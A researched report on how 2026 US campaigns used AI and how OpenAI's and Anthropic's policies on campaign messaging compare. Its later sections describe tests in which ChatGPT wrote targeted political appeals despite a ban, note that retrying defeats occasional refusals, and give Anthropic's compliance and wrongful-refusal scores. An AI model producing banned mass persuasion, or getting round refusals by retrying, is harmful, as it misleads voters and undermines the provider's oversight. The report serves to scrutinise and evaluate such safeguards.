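In the May survey, 18 percent of respondents, or about 12 people, said they used AI for chatbots or automated replies to voters. That category includes both bots that argue for a candidate and bots that only give out polling hours. Campaigns & Elections reported that 53 percent used AI to make material for advertisements.

Both surveys may also overstate the use of AI, because people interested in it are more likely to answer questions about it. They cover a particular part of the profession, and neither would include a volunteer who writes texts for a city council candidate. Owners and partners of firms made up 57 percent of the AAPC's respondents, and only 13 percent worked in field organising.

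### Payments to OpenAI

Federal candidates must report their spending, so their filings are stronger evidence than survey answers. The Washington Post analysed these filings in September 2026 and found that 39 congressional candidates and about 30 political committees and parties had paid OpenAI. Only two of the candidates gave advertising as the purpose.

There were 470 seats in Congress up for election that year, so 39 candidates is a small share of the field. Yet 82 percent of consultants in the AAPC survey said their firms paid for AI tools. The most likely explanation is that most AI use doesn't appear in the filings.

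Campaign finance reports can omit small payments. A candidate's committee generally has to itemise payments to a company only once they pass $200 in an election cycle, which takes eleven months for a single subscription at $20 a month. Staff may use free versions or their own accounts. A count of payments to OpenAI also leaves out campaigns that use only Claude or Gemini.

Campaign filings show even less about AI use by outside firms. If a consultant writes a campaign's emails with the firm's own ChatGPT account, or an AI texting service sends its messages, the campaign reports a payment to the consultant or the service, but not which model they used. According to the AAPC, 61 percent of consulting firms with more than 25 employees pay for business-level AI tools, compared with 14 percent of firms with five or fewer. A firm could use one account for dozens of candidates without it appearing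 in any of their filings.

The stated purpose of a payment reveals little about what the campaign did with the model. A campaign could write "software subscription" whether it used the model to draft an internal memo or 100,000 texts to voters. One that knew it was breaking OpenAI's rules would have good reason to choose the vaguer description, so the two reports of "advertising" are poor evidence of how many candidates used ChatGPT for it.

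### Work that voters don't see

Practitioners have given some details that the filings lack. Matt Lusty, a partner at the consultancy Election Hive, told Deseret News that many consultants use AI to draft speeches and social media statements and to research opponents. Ben Haynes of Elevate Strategies said some campaigns use AI to write entire websites, mail pieces and speeches, and that voters tend to notice.

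The fullest account of one set of races comes from a closed-door meeting that Higher Ground Labs' sister institute held after the California primary in June 2026. Campaign staff and technologists described using AI to produce and repurpose content, write fundraising copy and analyse data. Canvassing programmes used AI to analyse records of doorstep conversations and decide whom to try to persuade, and opposition researchers used it to search campaign finance data.

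Some campaigns used AI to help build their software. Volunteers on one campaign for governor made a canvassing app within weeks, and more than 200 people used it to reach over 14,000 doors. On a congressional campaign, two engineers built a system for canvassing, phone banking and events. Higher Ground Labs reports that the campaign used it to knock on more than 500,000 doors and place 1.5 million calls, at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. The engineers also connected the campaign's database to Claude so staff could query it in plain English.

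These uses make human contact with voters cheaper without requiring the model to write anything persuasive, so a provider's ban on all AI-written persuasion wouldn't cover them. They could still change votes if having more conversations with real canvassers does.

Another tool at the meeting, a relational organising platform, came closer to writing to voters. It translated campaign material automatically, so a supporter could take a message written in English and send it to a friend on WhatsApp in Spanish or Hindi. The campaign writes the argument and the model only translates it, but the translation can reach people whose language none of the campaign's writers know.

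Higher Ground Labs invests in such tools and encourages progressive campaigns to adopt them, so its examples are probably among the most successful. It does not compare these examples with similar campaigns that didn't use the tools.

A single process can also mix internal work with messages to voters. Anchor Change describes a system that a progressive developer was building in spring 2026. After leaving a house, a canvasser records a voice memo. An AI agent transcribes the memo, notes which issues came up, writes the voter a message that sounds like the candidate, and queues it in the campaign's texting software. This is personalisation, but a campaign answering a survey could reasonably call it drafting, data analysis or voter targeting.

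Republican strategists have also started using models to imitate voters. Axios reported that the company Aaru builds groups of AI agents that stand in for an area's electorate, and that campaigns poll the agents or show them advertisements. Satisfied customers told Axios that the agents represent local voters well and cost far less than a poll, but no one seems to have published a comparison with how real voters responded to the same advertisements. Tappin and colleagues found a large benefit from matching videos to viewers, but only after measuring how thousands of people reacted to each video. If the simulations are accurate, campaigns could use them for microtargeting and avoid most of the expense of measuring those reactions.

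### From phone callers to texting agents

The first well-known attempt to have AI talk to voters for a campaign was Ashley, an AI phone caller. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, was using Ashley, which had made thousands of calls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The companies behind Ashley said no campaign had previously used interactive AI calls customised to each recipient. In The Nation (2024), one of Ashley's makers predicted "tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of the year".

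Calling on that scale doesn't seem to have become normal. In April 2026, a Republican operative still described AI agents that phone voters to persuade them as something for the future, according to Axios.

Presidential candidates Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had chatbots that imitated them in the 2024 race. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy bots, and Kennedy's came back on another provider's model, the Social Science Research Council reports. Voters had to seek these bots out, so they reached only people who were already curious about the candidate. Texting services instead send a message to everyone on a list.

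That business grew quickly in 2026. Tom Carroll of Convos told NPR in July that the company had helped ten campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of more than 100 in 2026. Its clients included the group that texted voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. Carroll called the product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and said it replies within 30 seconds in any language. Akillion, a competitor of Convos and Vector Political, sells what its chief executive, Aaron Sheeks, calls a trained AI employee that can discuss policing or taxes with voters.

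Akillion's product for candidates, IONCandidate, runs on the texting service Subtext and replies in the candidate's voice. Subtext advertises IONCandidate as needing no "staff training or manual oversight", but CMOtech US reports that it passes sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff. These can both be accurate if the software selects which conversations a person sees and nobody has to read the others.

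The vendors sell information about voters as well as conversations with them. Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often. Akillion adds each exchange to the voter's file, so campaigns can group people by what they said instead of by age or party. A campaign can benefit from this information even if the bot changes no minds. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agents record what voters care about and only "in some cases" try to change their minds, so a vendor's count of conversations is a poor measure of attempted persuasion.

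Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, described his texting bot as a way to make people feel heard. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. He said using the bot was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Candidates with few volunteers have the most to gain from a machine that answers texts, which may explain why he used one despite his views.

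Nearly everything known about the size of this trade comes from companies that profit from appearing busy, and their clients rarely help check the numbers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that candidates prefer to keep quiet about using AI texting, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because they don't know how the public will react. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in their first text but does not require it, according to Campaigns & Elections. In the May survey, only 12 percent of campaign professionals said they always disclose AI in material for voters. Reporters and recipients therefore can't easily count the campaigns that use it.

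### Vendors that refuse

Some established texting companies won't let AI write to voters. Josh Justice of Peerly told NPR that he considers the practice unethical. He accepts AI for analysing data or guiding volunteers, and he thinks a campaign that uses a persuasive bot should tell voters immediately. He said a disclaimer would make the practice "a lot better" but would defeat the original purpose of this kind of texting, which was to connect voters with people.

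Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, objects to chatbots on practical grounds. He said a chatbot can give voters false information, and a hostile recipient can lead it into saying "some pretty horrific things". The damage is greater, he said, if it speaks in the candidate's voice, as IONCandidate does. A campaign could reduce that risk by having staff approve each reply, but it would then save much less labour.

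Both companies sell software for human texters, so AI agents threaten their business, and their ethical arguments warrant some caution. Convos and Vector Political likewise have reasons to play down the risks. Rifkin's objection is easier to assess, because experiments on persuasive chatbots found that a substantial share of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Bots restricted to the campaign's own material may be more accurate, but their vendors haven't published error rates.

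### Advertisements made with AI

The largest sums in news coverage of AI and campaigns concern advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, published the first count for the 2026 elections that May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It found that at least $19.7 million had been spent on advertisements that sponsors had made or altered with AI, about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion spent on advertising for congressional and gubernatorial races. The total for AI advertisements then rose steeply.

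| Count in 2026 | Advertisements | Spending | Without an AI label | From the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | – | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 73% | 81% |
| November | – | $187 million | – | 90% |

The September figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The same researchers had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads for 2024.

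*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item that credits the journalism institute Poynter, gives the November total. This total probably continues the same count, since the item puts it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits the Wesleyan baseline. The item also says that 90 percent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier data. Raising the Republican share from 81 percent in October to 90 percent would have required almost 200 new advertisements, even if all of them were Republican. The 90 percent may instead refer to spending. Republicans accounted for 88 percent of spending in October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

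The Wesleyan Media Project found these advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and having its staff look for artificial-looking images. It acknowledges that this method undercounts them. The method probably also understates the unlabelled share, because labelled advertisements are easier to find. In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 69 percent of the count and 78 percent of the spending, so they cost more on average than labelled ones. About 30 states require some form of disclaimer, but no federal rule does.

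The tally covers synthetic pictures, video and sound, so it is of very little use for measuring persuasive text. If ChatGPT writes a script and an actor reads it on camera, the coders see no sign of AI. But if a human writes the script and the producer uses AI to generate a shot of two people shaking hands, the tally includes the whole advertisement and all the money the sponsor spent on showing it, which may be thousands of times what the AI cost.

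Even when an advertisement is an obvious deepfake, the public usually doesn't know whether a person or a language model wrote the words. One advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Either a language model or a member of Paxton's staff could have written the monologue.

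Democrats paid for only 12 percent of the advertisements in the October count, though about half of Democratic consultants used AI every day. Their reluctance seems to apply mainly to AI that voters can see. If so, the advertising figures exaggerate the gap between the parties in the use of language models. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes some of the reluctance to a wish to avoid offending Democratic supporters, and told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to tolerate AI advertisements.

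### Cases outside the United States

The best-known foreign cases also mostly involve synthetic voices. Before India's 2024 general election, politicians had companies clone their voices and phone voters with personal greetings. Wired reported an industry estimate of more than 50 million such calls in two months. In Pakistan, Imran Khan's party played a speech in a clone of his voice at an online rally in December 2023, while he was in prison. The party said he had supplied notes for the speech through his lawyers. Neither campaign needed a language model, since a person could write each script and software could insert voters' names in the Indian calls.

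Indonesia's 2024 election is a clearer case of AI-written text. Reuters reported in February 2024 that a political consultant there had built an app called Pemilu.AI on OpenAI's models, and that it produced speeches and campaign strategies for particular localities. As in the American texting business, a vendor stood between the AI company and the candidates, but in Indonesia the candidates delivered the words themselves.

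### Common, rare and unmeasured uses

Campaigns commonly use language models for research, summarising and drafting. The evidence comes from more than one survey and more than one party, and the practitioners who describe these uses have little reason to exaggerate something so ordinary. Synthetic images and video have become common in Republican advertising but remain unusual in Democratic advertising.

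Few campaigns let a model converse with voters. Even if Convos had 100 clients, they would be a small fraction of the campaigns for federal, state and local office in an election year. But a few campaigns can still reach many people. The Wisconsin operation and Vector Political's texts in the first half of 2026 total more than 3.5 million messages, although only about one in a hundred led to a conversation. AI phone calls that try to persuade voters appear to be even rarer in the United States.

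Nobody has measured how much of the writing that reaches voters comes from a language model, or how many campaigns use one to write a different message for each person. Suppose a consultant asks ChatGPT for a fundraising email, changes two sentences and sends it to 200,000 people through ordinary mailing software. The AAPC's survey would count the consultant as one more daily user, and the campaign's filing would list a payment to the consultant, but the advertising tally would not include the email.

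## What the providers' policies forbid and allow

A consultant who has ChatGPT write a fundraising email and sends it to 200,000 people is probably breaking OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's rules allow her to do the same with Claude if the email is truthful and open about who sent it. OpenAI has banned campaigning since 2023 and has gradually spelled out what that covers. Anthropic started with a similar ban, widened it in 2024, and has since narrowed it to rules mostly about deception.

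### OpenAI's ban

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) begins in February 2021, when OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. At the time, developers had to submit their applications for review. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register, saying it would monitor for violations instead. Since then, campaign software vendors have not had to tell OpenAI in advance what they are building.

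From March 2023, OpenAI's policy banned building products for political campaigning or lobbying, Semafor reported that year. A dispute with FiscalNote suggests how OpenAI read the rule. FiscalNote had claimed in a press release that ChatGPT would make the lobbying industry more productive, but removed the claim after OpenAI objected. One of FiscalNote's products, VoterVoice, helps interest groups send officials hundreds of millions of targeted messages. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to advise advocacy groups on the subject lines and links in their emails. OpenAI was apparently already treating help with a person's own message differently from mass messaging.

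OpenAI's changelog describes the policy revision of 10 January 2024 only as clearer and more specific to each service. OpenAI suspended the developer of the Dean Phillips chatbot the same month, so it still considered campaign chatbots prohibited. It was less clear whether other uses were allowed. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements for different personality types and judged that this was within the rules.

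In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different products with a single set, which covered campaigning in part of one line. That line prohibits "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (demobilisation means discouraging people from voting). It appears in a list of uses that manipulate or deceive people, next to scams and academic dishonesty. Taken literally, it would forbid a volunteer to ask ChatGPT to plan a rally.

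OpenAI's 2026 guidance is narrower and much more detailed. It defines campaigning as generating or distributing scaled campaign messaging that argues, openly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. According to OpenAI, nobody may use its services to:

- produce campaign messages at scale;
- automate outreach to voters;
- decide which people should get which message;
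- run a public campaign chatbot;
- connect message-writing to another company's distribution software.

The ban on individualised or segmented messages applies "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", so a campaign can't defend itself by showing that staff approved every message.

Campaigns may use the models for internal memos, research, coding, compliance and data analysis. They may also use them to draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. In its October 2026 election update, OpenAI also permits "everyday writing" and translation.

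The guidance does not set a number for "scaled". Five hundred volunteers could read one ChatGPT-written phone script to 50,000 voters, and the guidance seems to allow it because people deliver the words. If the campaign texted the same script to those voters, it would break the rule. "Scaled" seems to depend less on the size of the audience than on how much human work each contact takes.

Other permitted uses overlap with banned ones. The relational organising platform translated supporters' messages into Hindi and Spanish, and OpenAI allows translation. But OpenAI also warns campaigns against any workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content", and translating one message for thousands of supporters to pass on could well count as adapting it.

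OpenAI's definition of "campaigning" doesn't cover arguments about an issue if they don't favour a candidate, party or ballot measure. A group could have ChatGPT write thousands of messages in favour of a universal basic income without falling under that definition, although it might break the separate ban on lobbying.

### Anthropic's changing rules

Anthropic has published five versions of its policy since September 2023, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

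Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from using Claude for "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums", or for political advocacy or lobbying. These prohibitions did not cover private individuals.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, forbade all users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", which included asking for votes, money or public support. Because the ban covered issues, a resident who had Claude write to the local newspaper in favour of a bicycle lane would have broken it. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported that the violations the company found in election-related conversations were mainly political campaigning. Because the rule was so broad, many of those users may only have been asking for help with an ordinary political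 letter.

The September 2025 version dropped the general ban. It forbade "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", along with several kinds of deception and any systematic vote solicitation that could undermine an election's integrity. Ordinary campaign writing became acceptable. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil.

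Anthropic has now removed the targeting rule too. It announced its current policy on 8 October 2026, and the policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections. The targeting ban therefore covered the whole midterm campaign, and the 2028 presidential race will be the first without it, unless Anthropic changes its policy again. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but deleting this one gives campaigns more freedom.

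The current text of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a section headed "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes". It forbids using Claude to:

- send voters or officials automated calls or messages "at scale that conceal their artificial origin";
- produce content or run accounts that "falsely appear to come from or on behalf of a real candidate";
- spread "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts";
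- disrupt voting, counting or certification;
- keep people from voting "through deception or intimidation".

A new section on deceptive campaigns covers invented supporters, fake news outlets and attempts to hide a message's sponsor. Spam remains forbidden, though the policy doesn't define it. Public-facing chatbots must disclose that they are AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface, but don't have to name Claude.

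None of these rules, except perhaps the one on spam, limits how many truthful, openly sponsored messages a campaign can produce. The policy also states that it does not exclude any line of business as such, so a company that sells AI texting to candidates can be a legitimate customer.

Anthropic's written enforcement terms have become stricter. The 2025 policy allowed the company to act when it learned of a violation, and the new one allows it to act on suspicion, as Rijo points out. It also adds warnings to the list of possible penalties.

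### Who must comply, and what triggers each rule

| Policy | Who must comply | What it forbids campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Builders of products | Products for campaigning or lobbying |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | All users | "Political campaigning", undefined |
| OpenAI, 2026 guidance | All users | Scaled messages, automated outreach, matching voters to messages, public chatbots |
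| Anthropic, September 2023 | Businesses | Targeted campaigns, advocacy |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | All users | Advocacy for any candidate, party, issue or position |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | All users | Targeting from personal data, deception |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | All users | Deception, voter suppression, disruption |

Both companies' current rules cover vendors. Anthropic's rules apply to anyone who submits inputs to its models, including developers, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and end users of products built on it. They therefore cover a campaign that types its platform into a vendor's dashboard, even if the campaign has never dealt with Anthropic. Strictly speaking, they also cover a voter who replies to the campaign's texts.

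Anthropic also prohibits companies from building or marketing tools for astroturfing (making a campaign look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people), so a vendor can break the policy before anyone sends a message. OpenAI likewise prohibits building a public campaign chatbot, even if it doesn't mislead anyone.

An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* was closer to Anthropic's approach. It required users not to mislead people about "the nature and source of Outputs" and to disclose AI assistance where applicable. A texting bot would have broken that rule if it pretended to be a volunteer, but not if it introduced itself as AI. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies only in Google products and services that refer to it, so a campaign using Gemini has to check the terms of the particular product.

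Companies have generally been more open about their rules than about how they enforce them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported on ten leading developers. All ten published lists of permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

Anthropic's 2025 rule banned personal targeting but allowed persuasive conversations with voters. The experiments on persuasion suggest that it restricted the wrong thing. Dropping the rule in 2026 probably gave campaigns little extra persuasive power, but it removed a protection for voters' personal data. OpenAI's rule covers both targeting and conversation.

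### One campaign, five tasks

Suppose a candidate for Congress wants a model to do five jobs. Her campaign tells the truth and signs its messages.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write one fundraising email for the whole mailing list | Probably banned | Allowed |
| Write 500 variants of a text message | Banned | Allowed, if the campaign doesn't conceal their origin |
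| Score a voter list | Banned | Mostly allowed |
| Run a candidate chatbot | Banned | Allowed, with disclosure |

The speech is the only task that both companies clearly allow. OpenAI permits it because a person will deliver the words. If the campaign later pastes the same text into a mass email, it has probably used ChatGPT to produce scaled messaging, even though ChatGPT did no additional work.

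The fundraising email is the hardest case under OpenAI's rules. The guidance names campaign emails among its examples of banned content, mentions donors as well as voters, and covers implied advocacy. But it also allows "everyday writing", and a fundraising email is a single piece of writing that asks for money rather than votes. OpenAI would probably allow an email to one major donor but not one to 200,000 people. Asking ChatGPT only to polish a staff member's draft may not make the mass email acceptable, because the guidance applies to adapting mass messages as well as creating them.

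The 500 text messages clearly break OpenAI's rules, whether the campaign writes them for different groups of voters or only wants to test which wording works best. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbade variants based on individual voters' profiles as targeting, but not variants for random testing, which used no personal data. Anthropic now allows both, but it would still forbid 500 messages that pretend to come from 500 different supporters.

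It is unclear when a text "conceals" its artificial origin. A message signed by an invented volunteer surely does, but one that gives the campaign's name and doesn't mention AI may not, since Anthropic requires disclosure only for chatbots and agents that communicate directly with people. If a voter writes back and the model answers, that requirement applies, and a vendor using Claude would need to add a disclosure.

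Scoring a voter list means estimating how likely each person is to vote or to change sides. OpenAI forbids using its models to assess which voter should receive which message. It also forbids classifying people by their personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes, so a campaign could not use the models to score voters even if it used the scores only to decide whom to contact. Yet OpenAI allows coding and the analysis of campaign data. A staff member could have ChatGPT write an ordinary statistics program, then run it on the campaign's own computer. The model would never receive a voter's name, and the program might produce the same scores. Whether this counts as using the service to choose recipients depends on how broadly OpenAI reads its rule.

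Anthropic no longer has a rule specifically about scoring voters, but it forbids rating people on their trustworthiness or "social behavior" without notifying them or getting their consent. A score based on age and party registration seems safe, but one based on how often someone has voted might count as rating social behaviour. A campaign that built its scores from people's online activity or associations would also risk breaking the surveillance rules.

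The two policies differ most on chatbots. OpenAI forbids public campaign chatbots, apparently including one that only gives out polling hours, since its example covers any automated campaign system that interacts with voters. Anthropic allows them if they disclose that they are AI. The Wisconsin bot, which introduced itself as a virtual assistant, would have met that condition. A bot that speaks in the candidate's voice could also be acceptable if the candidate authorises it and it discloses that it is AI. Such a bot would be less likely to be acceptable if an outside group ran it, since the words would only appear to come from the candidate.

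Anthropic's ban on false political information is harder for a chatbot to satisfy because it covers unintentional errors. At the error rate in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a bot that made ten claims per conversation would get about two wrong, and would technically break the policy with nearly every voter who talked to it. A campaign could reduce errors by limiting its bot to checked material, and Claude may be more accurate than the models in that study. But a campaign can't promise in advance that a persuasive bot will comply, as it can with a speech that staff have read.

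### The case for a ban

OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Voters may need an election or two to learn that a friendly text can come from software, and legislators need time to decide what campaigns must disclose. But OpenAI's guidance gives no way to tell when society has adapted. By the end of 2026, the ban was more than three and a half years old, and vendors had sent voters millions of texts backed by AI during that time. Defenders of the ban can reply that a large provider's refusal still slows the spread of these tools, and that people adapt more easily to gradual change.

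Uncertainty about how persuasive the models are is another reason for caution, because a provider can lift a ban later more easily than a country can rerun an election. When OpenAI introduced its rule in 2023, researchers had not yet run the large experiments on persuasion in conversation, and there is still no field trial of a campaign's bot.

The ban makes this uncertainty harder to resolve, because a campaign that is breaking its provider's terms is unlikely to publish a trial of its bot. The uncertainty is also greater for some uses than for others, so it is a good argument against letting a bot hold 20,000 conversations with voters but a weaker one against fundraising emails, which campaigns have sent for years and which a model mainly makes quicker to write.

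A provider may also want to avoid appearing to take sides. A company that sold campaign bots to both parties would have to explain any difference between the bots, such as the gap in accuracy between the Trump and Harris bots in the *Nature* study. Before each launch, Anthropic tests whether Claude treats requests from across the political spectrum equally, and it reported scores of 95 and 96 percent for two of its 2026 models. Helping both sides equally would also be neutral, but the test measures how Claude responds to political prompts, and two bots could pass it and still differ in how many votes they win.

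### The case against

Campaigns may lawfully write 500 versions of a text by hand, so a ban on using a model to do it restricts a tool for producing legal speech. A private company can still set its own terms, because constitutional protections of speech bind only governments. The objection to such a ban is therefore mostly about fairness. A rich campaign can hire writers and phone staff, while a candidate like Ace Parsi in West Virginia has nobody to do that work without a bot.

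Cheap writing might not help such candidates much, though, because nearly all the cost of a chatbot conversation comes from finding a voter to start one. A campaign with more money could still buy far more conversations. If both sides had bots, the poorer campaign would answer its own voters' texts more quickly but might not catch up with the richer one.

Critics can also call OpenAI's lines arbitrary, since it allows a speech and probably forbids an email with the same words. The distinction has some logic, because a speech or a doorstep conversation takes a person's time, which limits how many a campaign can do, and automated messages have no such limit. But that explains the ban on chatbots better than the ban on a single email, which campaigns could already send to everyone at almost no cost.

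Anthropic's rule against misleading political claims is difficult to enforce because the company has to judge whether a candidate has misrepresented her opponent's record, which is often what the two campaigns are arguing about. OpenAI can apply much of its rule without deciding who is right, because it only has to establish that a customer is running a campaign chatbot or mass-producing messages. A provider that wants to stay out of political disputes might reasonably prefer OpenAI's blunter rule.

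The most practical objection to a ban is that it rewards campaigns that ignore it. Semafor predicted a similar problem in 2023: even if OpenAI caught most violators, other companies would gladly sell similar AI to political clients. Anthropic's policy now lets campaigns do openly much of what OpenAI forbids. Honest campaigns are therefore at less of a disadvantage, because they can switch to Claude, but OpenAI's ban also keeps less AI persuasion away from voters.

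The ban still affects companies that need to advertise what they sell, as FiscalNote did. A vendor whose whole product depends on one provider has even more to lose. A staff member who asks ChatGPT for a fundraising email has no product to advertise and can open an account with another provider the same day.

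## Outside tests of whether the policies hold

The staff member may not have to switch providers, because ChatGPT has often written such messages despite the ban. Journalists and researchers have tested this by sending models requests that the provider's policy seems to forbid and seeing whether they refuse. Outsiders can observe refusals more easily than other enforcement. A provider can also answer a request, flag the account and suspend it later, which a test of a few prompts would probably miss.

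### Press tests of ChatGPT

The Washington Post tested OpenAI's ban in August 2023, about five months after the company introduced it. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, ChatGPT immediately wrote both texts the Post asked for: a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and an argument to win young city dwellers over to Joe Biden.

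That April, OpenAI had told Semafor that it was developing a classifier, an automated system for sorting requests, to flag those for large volumes of campaign text. Engadget took the Post's results as a sign that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its rules, but the Post's reporter had tried only a handful of prompts. ChatGPT evidently didn't refuse to write targeted messages one at a time, though OpenAI might still have noticed someone generating ten thousand of them.

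Mozilla (2024) ran a similar test on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its approach to that year's elections. Jesse McCrosky, an independent researcher working with Mozilla, used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to produce campaign advertisements for various types of voter. This took about five minutes and required no special prompting. The advertisements clearly violated OpenAI's policy at the time, which expressly forbade campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics".

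McCrosky pointed out that OpenAI could train the model to refuse such requests or add a rule against them to its standing instructions. Because the test had been easy, McCrosky concluded that OpenAI had probably done neither. OpenAI might still have had staff review suspicious use afterwards, but it had not responded by the time Mozilla published.

The Post's tests in 2026, which Slashdot quotes at length, had mixed results. In late July and early August, the Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. In early September, ChatGPT refused the same request and offered general fundraising language instead. When the Post asked for an email soliciting donations for a specific candidate, ChatGPT wrote it, then refused the identical request later the same day.

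OpenAI may have tightened its controls between August and September, but the difference in ChatGPT's responses could also be due to chance. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. If ChatGPT refused such requests half the time, one attempt in August and one in September would have a one-in-four chance of producing an answer and then a refusal. The email test shows that ChatGPT sometimes refused that request, but not how often.

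Occasional refusals are only a small obstacle to a campaign, because it can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of refusal, three attempts have an 87.5 percent chance of producing at least one answer. Even at a refusal rate of 90 percent, seven attempts are slightly more likely than not to produce an answer.

A campaign might lose little even if ChatGPT always refused to write messages aimed at mothers. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, generic messages were at least as persuasive as tailored ones, and ChatGPT still offered generic language. OpenAI's rule also covers generic messages sent at scale, so much of the banned activity was still possible despite the refusal.

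OpenAI has claimed that its detection and enforcement systems have improved since 2024, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. The press tests are consistent with some improvement in refusals, since the 2023 and 2024 tests reported no refusals, but they provide no evidence about detection.

### A persuasion experiment as a test of compliance

Chen and colleagues tested compliance on a much larger scale, though their main purpose was to measure persuasion. They recorded how often each chatbot agreed to argue for its assigned position. In August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 did so in every conversation. In November, newer models did so in all but one conversation, in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

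Chen and colleagues' compliance rate doesn't show that models break a ban on campaigning 100 percent of the time. In this academic study, the chatbots argued about the minimum wage and college tuition rather than a candidate, and OpenAI's current definition of campaigning wouldn't cover that. Chen and colleagues also describe persuasion as a legitimate part of democratic debate.

The result is more awkward for Anthropic, whose policy forbade advocacy for any political "issue or position" until September 2025. Read literally, that rule covered what Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to do in August, and the model complied every time. Claude's one refusal came in November, after Anthropic had dropped the rule. Anthropic may not have meant the rule to apply to research, but it apparently hadn't trained Claude to refuse issue advocacy in general.

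The set-up was also closer to a vendor's product than the press tests were. The researchers' software instructed each model to persuade, and a stranger then typed replies into a chat box. In the *Nature* study, bots with similar instructions argued for Harris and Trump, so the choice of policy questions is probably not the only reason refusals were so rare.

### Anthropic's own scores

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a test of how well Claude follows the company's election rules. The test used 600 prompts modelled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or about one mistake. The test counts wrongful refusals as mistakes, so a model that refused everything would score 50 percent.

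These scores measure compliance with Anthropic's policy, which allows campaigns to use Claude for ordinary writing. A model that wrote a mass fundraising email could get full marks while breaking OpenAI's rule. The scores show that Claude can distinguish obviously deceptive election requests from innocent ones, but they don't show that a model could enforce a ban on campaigning.

Claude does worse in longer conversations. In April, Anthropic also simulated the step-by-step tactics of people running influence operations, which try to manipulate opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent.

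In July, Anthropic added a test of long conversations about elections, which it describes in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its report on tests of the model. Simulated users act out 12 scenarios and push a little further with each message. The scenarios include targeting voters by psychological profile, writing code to help clone officials' voices, and packaging fabricated election claims to go viral. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times with different simulated users and conversation lengths, for a total of 120 conversations.

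Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares several models on both kinds of test. The first two columns of results cover single prompts sent through the API, and the last two cover long conversations.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Legitimate requests refused | Appropriate responses, API | Appropriate responses, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
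| Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% | 91% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% | 87% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 88% | 93% |

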